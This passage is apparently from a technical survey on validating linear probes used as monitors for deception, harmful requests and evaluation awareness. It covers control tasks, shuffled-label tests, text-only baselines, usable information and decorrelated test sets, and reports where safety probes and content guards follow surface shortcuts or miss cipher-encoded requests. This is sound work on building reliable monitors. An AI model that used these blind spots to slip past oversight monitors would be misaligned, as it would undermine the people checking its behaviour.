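A probe's accuracy does not show how difficult the labels were to learn from the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. One way is to send the labels in blocks, using a probe trained on the blocks already sent to predict the next one. Each label then takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, so a confident correct prediction takes almost no bits.

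Sending 1,000 labels, half of them "deceptive", takes 1,000 bits without a probe. If a probe trained on the first 100 labels gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 from then on, the total is 100 bits for the first block and 900 × 0.152 ≈ 137 for the rest, or 237 bits. If another probe needs 500 labels to reach the same level, the total is 500 + 76 = 576 bits. Both probes end with the same accuracy, but the regularity behind the shorter code is much easier to learn from the activations. Voita and Titov found their measure more informative and more stable than ordinary probe scores. However, it doesn't favour the target over a shortcut. A fixed prompt that always accompanies deception is very easy to learn and would produce a very short code.

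Researchers also disagree about whether a probe should be simple. According to Belinkov, Pimentel and colleagues argued that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of the information in a model's activations. In place of control tasks they proposed control functions, which change the activations instead of the labels. If h stands for the activations, z for the property and c for a function that discards part of h, the gain is

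G = I(z; h) − I(z; c(h))

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. For a monitor, c could discard everything except the identity of the prompt template, and G would be what the activations reveal about deception beyond the template. Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz later found the two approaches almost equivalent, in theory and in experiments.

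A more serious objection concerns what the control score measures. Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe itself can learn random labels, which implies that it should learn them about equally well from any activations. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running the part-of-speech tasks on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. They used the usual probes and a method that trains vectors to place before the text, so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

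| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, untrained GPT-2 | Random tags, untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Multi-layer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

All three methods learned the random tags much better from the trained network than from the untrained one, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. The two kinds of control also give conflicting results for prompting. It has the lowest selectivity on the trained model, which suggests that it memorises the most, but on the untrained model it barely beats the 12.6% accuracy of always choosing the most common tag.

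A control score therefore depends on both the probe and the activations. It measures how easily the probe can recognise recurring items in those activations and remember a label for each. The developer of a monitor still needs to know this about templates, but a difference in selectivity between two layers or models does not necessarily mean that one contains more information about the target than the other.

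### Untrained networks

The linear probe on untrained GPT-2 tagged 38.8% of words correctly, three times the rate for always choosing the most common tag, even though a network with random weights has learned no grammar. Different words still produce different activations in such a network, so a probe can learn that certain activations go with nouns.

A probe's accuracy on an untrained network depends on which weights are random. Hewitt and Liang placed an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's trained word vectors, and a linear probe on its output reached 96.3%, almost the same as the 96.6% it reached on ELMo's second layer. The control task suggests that training that layer added more than these accuracies show, because the probe learned random tags much better from the untrained network, scoring 75.7% against 65.2%. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the untrained network relied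 more on recognising individual words, whereas the probe on ELMo's second layer had to use information the model had computed from context.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers should make such comparisons routinely. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain. Because the researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of brain regions tested, the standard analysis found some that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper reports similar false findings from the language model BERT with random weights.

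To test a probe, the paper proposes training the same probe on B randomised copies of the network and computing

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (1 + B)

Here p is an upper bound on how often a network without the relevant training would do as well by chance. With 20 copies of such a network, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 copies can be enough for a result below the customary 0.05.

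The paper applied the test to three probes. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 randomised copies. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the randomised networks only in the middle layers. The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, a small model. The input vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly.

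BERT may still contain information about sentiment despite the failed test. Words such as "awful" reveal much of a review's sentiment, and they can still be detected after the text passes through random layers. The result suggests that a probe of this kind may detect little more than which words occur. If a monitor works equally well on an untrained network, that is a reason to try a classifier on the text alone, since the label seems to be available without any of the model's learned processing.

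### Shuffles that keep length in place

Shuffling all the labels in a dataset is the simplest test of a training pipeline. If the probe then repeatedly beats chance on held-out data, the pipeline has a leak. Braun (2026) finds in *Excess Separability* that the leak is usually in how the pipeline scales the activations or splits the examples. Comparing the real score with scores from many shuffles also gives a p-value, by the same formula as for randomised networks.

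But a complete shuffle removes every pattern from the labels, including uninteresting ones. Suppose deceptive answers tend to be longer than honest ones. A probe that measures only length will score higher on the real labels than on nearly all the shuffled ones, because shuffling breaks the link between length and label. The developer can control for this by sorting the answers into groups of similar length and shuffling the labels only within each group. Long answers are then still mostly labelled "deceptive", so the length probe does about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

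In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied two content guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, which are language models that classify requests to another model as safe or unsafe. They tested whether the guards still represent the content of a harmful request when an attacker disguises it with a cipher or invisible characters. They trained a linear probe on the guards' activations for harmful and harmless requests in plain text, then applied it without retraining to the activations for encoded versions of the requests.

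With unrestricted shuffling, the probe appeared to recognise harmful content under 17 of 19 encodings for Llama Guard and 12 for WildGuard. When the researchers shuffled labels only among requests of similar length, the numbers fell to 6 for Llama Guard and 7 for WildGuard. They also had a check that did not use the probe. Llama Guard's underlying language model could not decode 12 of the encodings at all, and WildGuard's could not decode 14. Assuming that the guards could not decode them either, at least 10 of the 17 findings and 7 of the 12 were false. Shuffling within length groups left only 1 false finding for Llama Guard and 3 for WildGuard.

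One of the remaining effects had been the largest in the first analysis. Llama Guard seemed to recognise 77% of harmful requests written in a Caesar cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, while blocking none of them. The result passed the length-matched test with the smallest p-value that 200 shuffles can give. But the underlying model could not read the cipher, and the probe's score was barely higher than on other unreadable encodings. Zhang and colleagues therefore also required a score clearly higher than the scores on those encodings, which left four encodings for each guard.

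The probe's training data also included the plain text of every request it later scored in encoded form. When the researchers trained it on half of the requests and tested it on encoded versions of the others, the highest AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.845, and Llama Guard lost another encoding. Comparing scores with unreadable encodings could not have revealed this memorisation of individual requests, because the probe can draw on it only when the encoding leaves a request recognisable.

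A developer who tries every layer and reports the best one needs a further precaution, because the best of many scores is high partly by luck. Zhang and colleagues accounted for this by picking the best combination of layer and token position in each shuffled dataset, as they did in the real one, and comparing the best real score with the best shuffled scores.

Researchers disagree about whether to retrain the probe after each shuffle. Zhang and colleagues kept it fixed and shuffled only the test labels. When they shuffled the training labels instead, the probe gave nearly constant scores on the encoded requests, so its AUROC stayed close to 0.5 and almost any real result looked significant. Braun argues for retraining. In his simulations, a resampling test with a fixed probe produced false findings in up to 9% of cases, while shuffling with retraining kept the rate at 2 to 2.5%. They disagree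 because their experiments differ. Braun trains and tests on parts of the same dataset, so luck in training contributes to the score. Zhang and colleagues had finished their probe before applying it to the encoded requests, and wanted to know whether its scores there matched the labels. Most pilot monitors resemble Braun's case. Retraining also takes little compute for some probes. Braun estimates that 1,000 shuffles across 24 layers take seconds on a laptop with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights.

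His paper also shows how subtracting a control score can go wrong. Braun wanted to detect whether a language model had trained on a benchmark, using a probe to separate the benchmark's questions from comparable questions the model had not seen. The probe could also separate the two sets by differences in style. In simulations without contamination, he subtracted from the probe's score the score of a control classifier that used only such surface differences. As the number of features in the control classifier grew from 96 to 1,200, the share of false findings rose from 3% to 99%. The classifier became less accurate because it had more features to fit from the same number of examples, so the gap between the scores widened even though the simulated model had not changed.

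Braun's final method estimates the effect of surface differences by comparing unseen questions with one another. On real models it produced one apparently significant result (p = 0.0075), but the estimated correction varied more from run to run than the shuffled scores did, and including that uncertainty raised p to 0.0745. Selectivity is also a difference between two estimates, so a developer should repeat both measurements before relying on a small gap.

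### A perfect result from the wrong signal

Suppose a developer collects 500 honest answers under prompt A and 500 deceptive ones under prompt B. A probe reaches an AUROC of 1.00 on held-out answers. The developer shuffles all the labels, retrains the probe and gets 0.50. Selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 0.50, which is about as high as it can be for AUROC. If none of 999 shuffles matches the real score, p is 0.001.

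A probe that used only the prompt would get the same scores. In the real data, the prompt predicts every label. After the shuffle, each prompt has about 250 labels of each kind, so it no longer predicts the label. The drop to 0.50 rules out memorising as the explanation for the score, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut such as using the prompt, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to the prompt as well as their link to deception.

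*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, sensibly recommends reporting control tasks and preferring simple probes. But it also takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target. The example shows that this is too strong, because the activations might encode the prompt and contain nothing about deception.

Controls that preserve the role of the prompt give a very different result. If the developer draws one random label per prompt and the two labels differ, the probe again scores 1.00 by recognising the prompt. Shuffling labels within each prompt changes nothing, because all 500 answers under prompt A are honest. The control score is therefore 1.00 in both cases, and selectivity is zero. This shows that the dataset cannot distinguish a probe that reads the prompt from one that detects deception, though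 it does not prove that the probe reads the prompt. Apollo Research's instructed pairs would give the same result, since the instruction determines every label.

If the link between prompt and label is imperfect, shuffling the labels within prompts can reveal a weaker signal. In the earlier invented dataset with a 95% link, a classifier that could also use a genuine trace of deception was no more accurate than one that read only the prompt. But its AUROC is about 0.99, compared with 0.95 for a classifier trained on labels shuffled within prompts. The gap shows that the activations contain information about deception beyond the prompt. To know to run this test, the developer must already suspect that the classifier is relying on the prompt.

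An untrained network can expose the shortcut even if the developer doesn't suspect it, as long as the shortcut lies in the prompts' wording. If prompts A and B are fixed texts, their words produce different activations even with random weights, and the attention layers mix traces of those words into the activations at the answer's tokens. A probe on the untrained network may then also score close to 1.00, which would show that the label can be read from the surface of the text.

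The test fails when only a trained network can detect the shortcut. Suppose the developer replaces the two prompts with 500 differently worded requests for honesty and 500 for dishonesty, with no telltale words in common. A probe on the untrained network might now score near 0.50, while a probe on the trained network still scores 1.00 because that network distinguishes the requests by meaning. Despite this gap, the trained network's probe may detect only whether the prompt asked for a lie.

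## Auditing the dataset before training a probe

A probe on an untrained network can show that surface features of the text predict the label. A developer can find this out sooner and with less effort by using a text-only baseline, a classifier that gets the same text and labels as the probe but no activations. The baseline needs no access to the monitored model, so the audit can begin with the first batch of labelled examples.

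### Words that predict the label

Most text-only baselines count words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) sets out a clear procedure, which it applies to probes for unsafe prompts. It turns each prompt into a list of numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary, using a weighting called TF-IDF. In the simplest version of TF-IDF, the number for a word is

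count in this prompt × ln(N/n)

where N is the number of prompts in the dataset and n is the number that contain the word. In a dataset of 1,000 prompts, each occurrence of a word found in only 10 of them contributes ln 100 ≈ 4.6, while a word found in 900 contributes about 0.1. A logistic regression then learns one weight per word, just as a linear probe learns one weight per entry of an activation vector.

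The paper tries classifiers based on single words, single words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and the prompt's length in characters alone. Every classifier uses the same eight splits of the data as the probe, and the best one, based on character sequences, serves as the baseline. Using the best one matters because a probe can easily beat a badly chosen baseline.

A baseline's learned weights show which words it relies on. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) examines a TF-IDF classifier that uses a model's responses to detect successful jailbreaks, where a user has tricked the model into giving harmful help. The classifier relied on phrases such as "start by" and "the following". It had learned the style of step-by-step instructions and missed harmful responses written in another style.

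A developer can also test words one at a time. If a word occurs in n examples, a share p̂ of them have the label "deceptive", and the share in the whole dataset is p₀, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

measures how far the word departs from chance. Suppose "pretend" occurs in 80 answers, 64 of them deceptive, in a dataset where half of all answers are deceptive. Then z = 0.3/0.056 ≈ 5.4, which is very unlikely to be luck. The usual cut-off of 1.96 would be too lenient here, because about 250 words in a vocabulary of 5,000 would exceed it by chance. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, cite theoretical evidence from Gardner and colleagues that large datasets are likely to contain some correlations of this kind. The developer therefore needs to know how strong they are as well as whether they exist.

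### Hiding part of the input

Another audit gives the classifier only part of each example. It comes from research on natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to decide this, but in 2018 Gururangan and colleagues, and separately Poliak and colleagues, reported patterns in Stanford's popular SNLI dataset that let models predict the label without the premise. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022) explain in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* that the people who wrote SNLI's hypotheses often made trivial changes to the premise, which left traces that predict the label. Researchers call these traces annotation artefacts.

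The developer of a deception monitor might give the classifier only the system prompt, only the user's question or only the length of the answer. A classifier given only the system prompt may beat chance for a legitimate reason, since models probably lie more often in situations that reward lying. Its score still shows how well a probe could do without any information about the answer.

### Usable information

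Accuracy is a poor measure for these comparisons. An accuracy of 90% is good when the two labels are equally common, but when 90% of the examples share a label, a classifier can reach it by always guessing that label. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead measure usable information, which Xu and colleagues introduced. It is how much an input reduces a classifier's uncertainty about the label.

The measure applies to a fixed family of classifiers V, such as all logistic regressions on word counts. Let f[x](y) be the probability that classifier f assigns to the correct label y when it sees input x, and f[∅](y) the probability it assigns when the input is empty. Then

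H_V(Y) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](y) that any f in V achieves

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any f in V achieves

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The usable information is the entropy of the labels without the input minus the uncertainty about the labels that remains once the input is known. The entropy without the input is 1 bit when two labels are equally common.

The amount of usable information depends on the family of classifiers. Encrypting a text removes none of its information in the ordinary mathematical sense, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but a word-count classifier can no longer use any of it. For the same reason, activations can hold more usable information than the text the model computes them from, although they can't hold more information in the ordinary sense.

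To estimate the measure, a developer trains one classifier with the input and another without it, then averages −log₂ of the probability each assigns to the correct label on held-out examples. Overfitting distorts the estimate. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models on SNLI for too long, the estimates fell sharply while test accuracy barely declined, because the models became less certain of correct labels well before they started predicting the wrong ones.

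A pointwise version measures how much the input helps with a single example:

PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

Here g is the classifier trained without the input and g′ the one trained with it. In the earlier invented dataset, the system prompt points to the right label in 95% of examples. With a classifier that uses only the prompt, each of those examples gets a value of 1 + log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.93 bits, and each of the other 5% gets 1 + log₂ 0.05 ≈ −3.32 bits. The average, 0.71 bits, is the usable information in the prompt. Examples with strongly negative values are worth checking, since they are either exceptions to a shortcut or labeling errors. Ethayarajh and colleagues found several wrong labels this way in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

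A third version measures what an input adds to something the classifier already has. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, define it for a baseline B as

I_V(X → Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, X)

Suppose the labels carry 1 bit, a text baseline leaves 0.30 bits of uncertainty, and a classifier with both text and activations leaves 0.25. The text then holds 0.70 bits of usable information, and the activations add 0.05 bits.

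Comparing two separate classifiers can give a different answer. If a probe on the activations alone leaves 0.40 bits of uncertainty, it has extracted 0.60 bits, which is 0.10 less than the text baseline. That would suggest the activations don't help, even though they improve the combined classifier. Hewitt and colleagues found a mild case in the language model ELMo, where they measured how much part-of-speech information each layer holds beyond the input word vectors. Subtracting separate scores gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while the conditional measure gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent loss between the layers was therefore information that the word vectors already held.

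The conditional measure can also detect a signal that accuracy misses. In the invented dataset, adding a genuine trace of deception that is right 90% of the time does not raise accuracy above 95%, but it reduces the remaining uncertainty from 0.29 bits to 0.17. The trace therefore adds about 0.12 bits of information.

Measuring how much activations add to the text requires collecting them, but the text baseline sets an upper limit in advance. If the text leaves 0.30 bits of uncertainty, activations can add at most 0.30 bits on that dataset. If it leaves only 0.01, even a perfect probe could add no more than 0.01, which random variation between training runs could easily hide. A developer who gets this second result can stop before storing any activations.

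### Fifty words in a hate-speech dataset

Ethayarajh and colleagues measured how much information BERT, an older language model, could use from different parts of the input. On SNLI, the full input provided between 1.06 and 1.31 bits on average, depending on the label. The hypothesis alone provided between 0.55 and 0.59 bits, roughly half, and the premise alone provided almost none. Shuffling the words reduced the usable information by less than 0.1 bits, even though word order should matter to whether one sentence implies another.

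They also examined a dataset of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The full text held 0.724 bits of usable information. Deleting everything except 50 potentially offensive words, mostly common slurs, left 0.490 bits, or 68% of the total. These words still added 0.482 bits when the classifier was already given each tweet's sentiment, so they were not simply a sign of negative sentiment.

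Retraining a classifier for every word in the vocabulary would take too long, so they kept the trained model and deleted one word at a time to find other informative words. In tweets labelled as neither hateful nor offensive, deleting "lame" removed an average of 4.4 bits of information. Deleting "clothes", the next word on the list, removed only 0.6 bits.

Slurs are evidence of hate speech, so a monitor should respond to them. But the dataset contains too few harmless messages with slurs and too few hateful messages without them. A classifier could do well on it and still miss hateful messages written in polite language.

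### Unit tests for a dataset

*Data Checklist*, by Zhang and colleagues, defines ten unit tests for datasets, similar to the small automatic pass-or-fail checks that developers write for software. The tests form five opposite pairs, and each test compares an amount of usable information with a tolerance ε, normally 0.01 bits. The developer picks a feature Φ, such as profanity, and writes Φ′ for everything else in the input.

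Four of the tests apply to the instructed pairs that Apollo Research used to train its best-known deception probe. Here Φ is the instruction to be honest or dishonest, and Φ′ is the scientific statement that follows it. The amounts in the table follow from how the pairs are built, assuming a classifier can tell the two kinds of instruction apart.

| Test | Passes when | Amount in instructed pairs | Result |
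|---|---|---|---|
| Inapplicability: the instruction alone does not predict the label | I(Φ → Y) < ε | 1 bit | Fails |
| Non-exclusivity: the statement alone helps to predict it | I(Φ′ → Y) > ε | 0 bits | Fails |
| Insufficiency: the full text adds something to the instruction | I(X → Y given Φ) > ε | 0 bits | Fails |
| Redundancy: the full text adds nothing to the statement | I(X → Y given Φ′) < ε | 1 bit | Fails |

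A developer could work this out by reading a few pairs, but patterns are harder to spot in larger datasets. Zhang and colleagues examined data for training models on human preferences, in which each example contains two responses and a record of which one people preferred. In a set taken from Reddit, the full text held 0.117 bits of usable information about that preference, and the difference in length between the responses held 0.066. After they removed pairs in which one response was more than twice as long as the other, a model trained on the rest wrote responses averaging 57 words instead of 109. Its accuracy at predicting preferences fell by only 0.11%. Word rarity held 0.006 bits, below the tolerance, although they had also suspected that people preferred responses with rarer words.

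The tolerance for the insufficiency test, which checks whether the text adds anything to the profanity, is a matter of judgement. For the tweets, Zhang and colleagues used a different language model and found that profanity accounted for 0.563 of 0.649 bits. The test passed with a tolerance of 0.01 and failed with 0.1. They consider the higher value reasonable for keeping any single feature from dominating.

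### Probes for harmful requests

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison of safety probes with a text-only baseline. They studied probes that classify a user's request as malicious or benign, using models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Following earlier work, they trained a support vector machine on the last-layer activations at the last token of the request. A support vector machine looks for the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin.

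Each training set combined one collection of malicious requests with one of benign requests. Accuracy was above 98% for every model on held-out requests from the same two collections. Wang and colleagues then trained probes on benign instructions from the Alpaca collection and malicious requests from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They tested these probes on three new collections, one benign (Dolly) and two malicious (HarmBench and AdvBench). The table shows some of the accuracies in per cent.

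| Model | Malicious training data | Same collections | Dolly (benign) | HarmBench (malicious) | AdvBench (malicious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |

The Qwen probe in the last row had the best results on both malicious collections but missed more than half of the requests in each.

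HarmBench contains only malicious requests, so accuracy there is the detection rate at the threshold set in training. It doesn't measure how well a probe ranks malicious requests above benign ones. The Gemma probe flagged none of HarmBench and 10.2% of Dolly, so those Dolly requests all scored higher than every HarmBench request. The published accuracies are compatible with an AUROC of 0, if every HarmBench request scored below every Dolly request, or about 0.90, if the HarmBench requests all scored just below the threshold and above the rest of Dolly. The probes did fail as alarms, though. The Llama probe flagged 13.0% of HarmBench and 14.4% of Dolly, so an alarm slightly lowered the odds that a request was malicious.

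To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first trained naive Bayes classifiers on the same data. These classifiers count how often each word, or sequence of two or three words, occurs in each class, and combine the counts as if they were independent. Their accuracy ranged from 0.84 to 1.00, with most results above 0.95, so classifiers that don't represent meaning could nearly match the probes on the original test sets.

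Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious request with something innocent while keeping the structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct label for these cleaned requests is benign, but the probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of them, an accuracy of 8% to 37%. They wrote in one table caption that accuracy stayed high on the cleaned requests, but their numbers and discussion contradict this.

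They then had GPT-4o reword the cleaned requests without changing their innocent meaning. The probes' accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The Llama 3.1 8B probe, for example, flagged 79% of the cleaned AdvBench requests but only 4% of the reworded ones. The last test used safe questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process", and the probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of them.

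These experiments are much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the naive Bayes scores, because they change the wording and the harmfulness separately. But GPT-4o was told to choose innocent words that sounded or looked like the harmful ones, and one example in its prompt turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". A model might reasonably take such a phrase for a misspelled harmful request. The cleaned requests also closely resemble requests from the probes' training collections, so some alarms may come from memorised examples. Rewording the harmful requests in the same way would show whether the probes stop flagging those too.

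Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing, but the training data may be a bigger cause than probing itself. They found the same failure with activations from the first, middle and last layers, and with two other kinds of classifier. However, they trained every probe on pairs of datasets that differed in source and style as well as harmfulness. When they asked the same models whether a request was safe, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on every dataset tested, including HarmBench and AdvBench, so the models could evidently recognise harmful requests.

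Joining collections from different sources gives a probe a shortcut, because it may be able to tell the sources apart even when both are harmless. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested this by applying two harm probes to two collections of harmless prompts, which a pure harm detector should not tell apart. A probe on a middle layer separated them with an AUROC of 0.792, and one on an early layer reached 0.866. The early-layer probe scored only 0.643 at separating harmful from benign prompts within a single benchmark, so it was better at recognising where a prompt came from than whether it was harmful. A developer can run a similar check with word counts alone before joining two collections.

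### Targets that word counts miss

Several papers from 2026 found probes that clearly beat a text-only baseline. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) trained probes on the internal states of three safety classifiers to predict when a classifier's verdict was wrong under a given policy. They designed one of their controls in response to Wang and colleagues. The probes caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had passed as safe, depending on the classifier and dataset. A TF-IDF baseline caught between 7% and 56%, and was always at least 21.6 percentage points behind the probes.

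The researchers point out that their target is different, so their result neither reproduces nor refutes the earlier one. The safety classifiers had probably caught many of the items with obvious wording, leaving a harder set for the word-count baseline. The researchers also tuned the probe's regularisation, the penalty on large weights, but left the baseline's at its default. Tuning the baseline too might have narrowed the gap.

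In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise what a user's query requires, such as looking something up, calculating or changing something in an outside system. They reduced one source of shortcuts in advance by writing many of the queries in families of eight, each of which kept the same setting and covered every combination of requirements. Probes on four models classified 92.5 to 94.8% of test queries correctly, compared with 83 to 86% for the text baselines. One baseline used sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model produces to represent a sentence's meaning.

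The gap between the probes and the baselines widened on queries with misleading wording. One such query mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need for live inventory data, but the query itself gives the requested number. The probes got 58 to 62% of these queries right, and the baselines got 36 to 39%. The probes therefore used information the baselines could not, but the misleading wording also lowered their accuracy by more than 30 points. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't rule out every stylistic shortcut.

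A probe's advantage over simple baselines can also differ between targets within one study. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with the best of four baselines that used only information about the question. The probes used activations from just before the model began to answer. When the task was to predict whether a model would refuse a question or answer it wrongly, the probe's advantage was 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. When the task was to predict whether Qwen's answer would be correct, the advantage was about 3 points or less, which was within the variation between test splits. Kazei adds that choosing the best of 29 layers favours the probe, so margins of a point or two may mean nothing.

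For other targets, word counts can be enough to do well on a benchmark. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) found that TF-IDF was strong on some standard safety benchmarks, especially when the same distinctive words appeared in the training and test data. It did much worse when they held out telling words, tested it on data matched for vocabulary or trained it on few labelled examples. These tests help identify which targets in a given benchmark can be predicted mostly from vocabulary and which require more. Lee and Kondor don't claim that probes always beat word counts.

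### What a strong or weak baseline implies

Naive Bayes's success gives Wang and colleagues reason to suspect that the probes rely on surface patterns, but equal scores can't confirm this. Suppose every harmful request in a dataset contains one of 50 words and no harmless request does. A classifier that detects those words scores 100%, and so does one that correctly classifies requests by their meaning. A perfect score on this dataset therefore doesn't show which of the two a probe resembles.

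A weak baseline also doesn't rule out confounders in the dataset. Word counts can only reveal confounders that appear in the vocabulary. They could miss the shortcut in the earlier example of 1,000 differently worded requests for honesty or dishonesty, as could a probe on an untrained network. A stronger text classifier given only the system prompt would expose this shortcut, but a developer has to think of testing the prompt alone, and some confounders depend on several parts of the input together. A speaker's persona or the topic of a conversation can also be present throughout the text without depending on particular words.

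If the text baseline is strong, collecting more data of the same kind won't help. *ObserverBench* (2026), a benchmark for tools that read a model's internal states, dropped one of its datasets for this reason. The dataset contrasted requests for dangerous help with harmless discussion of the same security topics. TF-IDF and a linear probe both solved it, even on a family of topics kept out of training. When the directions associated with revealing words were removed from the activations, the signal for the target disappeared too, which left no way to distinguish an internal sense of safety from the words themselves. The replacement study keeps the requested action the same and changes only the information about whether the user has permission for it.

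## Test sets that separate the target from its correlates

An audit that finds a shortcut in a dataset can't show whether a probe uses it. To test that, a developer needs a decorrelated test set, in which the suspected confounder no longer predicts the label. The replacement study in *ObserverBench* does this by changing only the user's permission, and Wang and colleagues used cleaned requests to identify harm probes that followed wording.

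The developer first names a property that might explain the probe's score, such as the system prompt, then builds examples in which this property and the target vary independently or always conflict. The test needs only a few examples and a pilot probe that takes little compute. With 100 examples of each label, the AUROC of a probe that scores at random has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so a score of 0.7 would be very unlikely to come from luck.

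### Independent and opposed test sets

In the earlier invented dataset, prompt A precedes 95% of the deceptive answers and prompt B precedes 95% of the honest ones. Suppose the developer compares three classifiers. The first uses only the prompt, and the second uses only a genuine trace of deception that is right 90% of the time. The third adds the two clues, using the weights calculated earlier, 2.94 for the prompt and 2.20 for the trace.

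In an independent test set, each prompt precedes equal numbers of deceptive and honest answers. In an opposed test set, prompt A precedes only honest answers and prompt B only deceptive ones. The three classifiers would have these AUROCs:

| Classifier uses | Original test set | Independent test set | Opposed test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Prompt and trace | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0 |
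| Trace only | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the opposed set, the combined classifier scores deceptive answers at most −2.94 + 2.20 = −0.74 and honest answers at least 0.74, so it ranks every pair in the wrong order. A developer who ran only this test could not distinguish the combined classifier, which does use evidence of deception, from the classifier that ignores the answers. The independent set distinguishes them, but an opposed set is better for finding out which signal a probe follows when two conflict.

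The developer wants the classifier that uses only the trace, but it scores lowest on the original test set. A developer who chose between pilots by those scores would discard it.

### Benchmark questions and casual conversation

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers often train probes for it by contrasting benchmark questions with ordinary chat messages, which differ in format as well as purpose. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) built four sets of prompts to separate format from purpose.

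Two of the sets count as evaluation. One contains questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, and the other contains the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about conversations. The other two sets count as deployment. One contains users' messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and the other contains ShareGPT messages that the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

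Devbunova trained logistic regressions on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of each prompt. Devbunova trained the standard probe on the 1,076 benchmark questions and 1,076 original ShareGPT messages, sampled to have similar lengths to the questions so that the probe would not use length. Devbunova trained a second probe on 80% of all four sets and tested it on the remaining 20%. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluations, followed by the results that three idealised classifiers would have.

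| Classifier | Benchmark questions (evaluation) | MuTual lines (evaluation) | ShareGPT messages (deployment) | Reformatted ShareGPT messages (deployment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Probe trained on all four sets | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |
| Detects only format | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Detects only purpose | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Detects only the source collection | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

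The standard probe behaved almost exactly like a format detector at every layer for which Devbunova gives results. Tone had little effect. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the ShareGPT messages in formal academic prose without a benchmark layout, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluations.

When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the messages, it sometimes filled in answers to the multiple-choice questions. The probe flagged only 55 to 70% of the reformatted messages until Devbunova removed the answers. A developer who uses a language model to build a decorrelated test set therefore has to check it for differences the model introduced.

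The labels are also somewhat doubtful. A reformatted message counts as deployment because a user wrote the original, but users rarely write requests as multiple-choice questions with four lettered options, so a careful reader might well take such a prompt for a test. The 94.5% still shows that the standard probe follows format, but it doesn't show that every one of these alarms is unreasonable.

### Did training on all four sets repair the probe?

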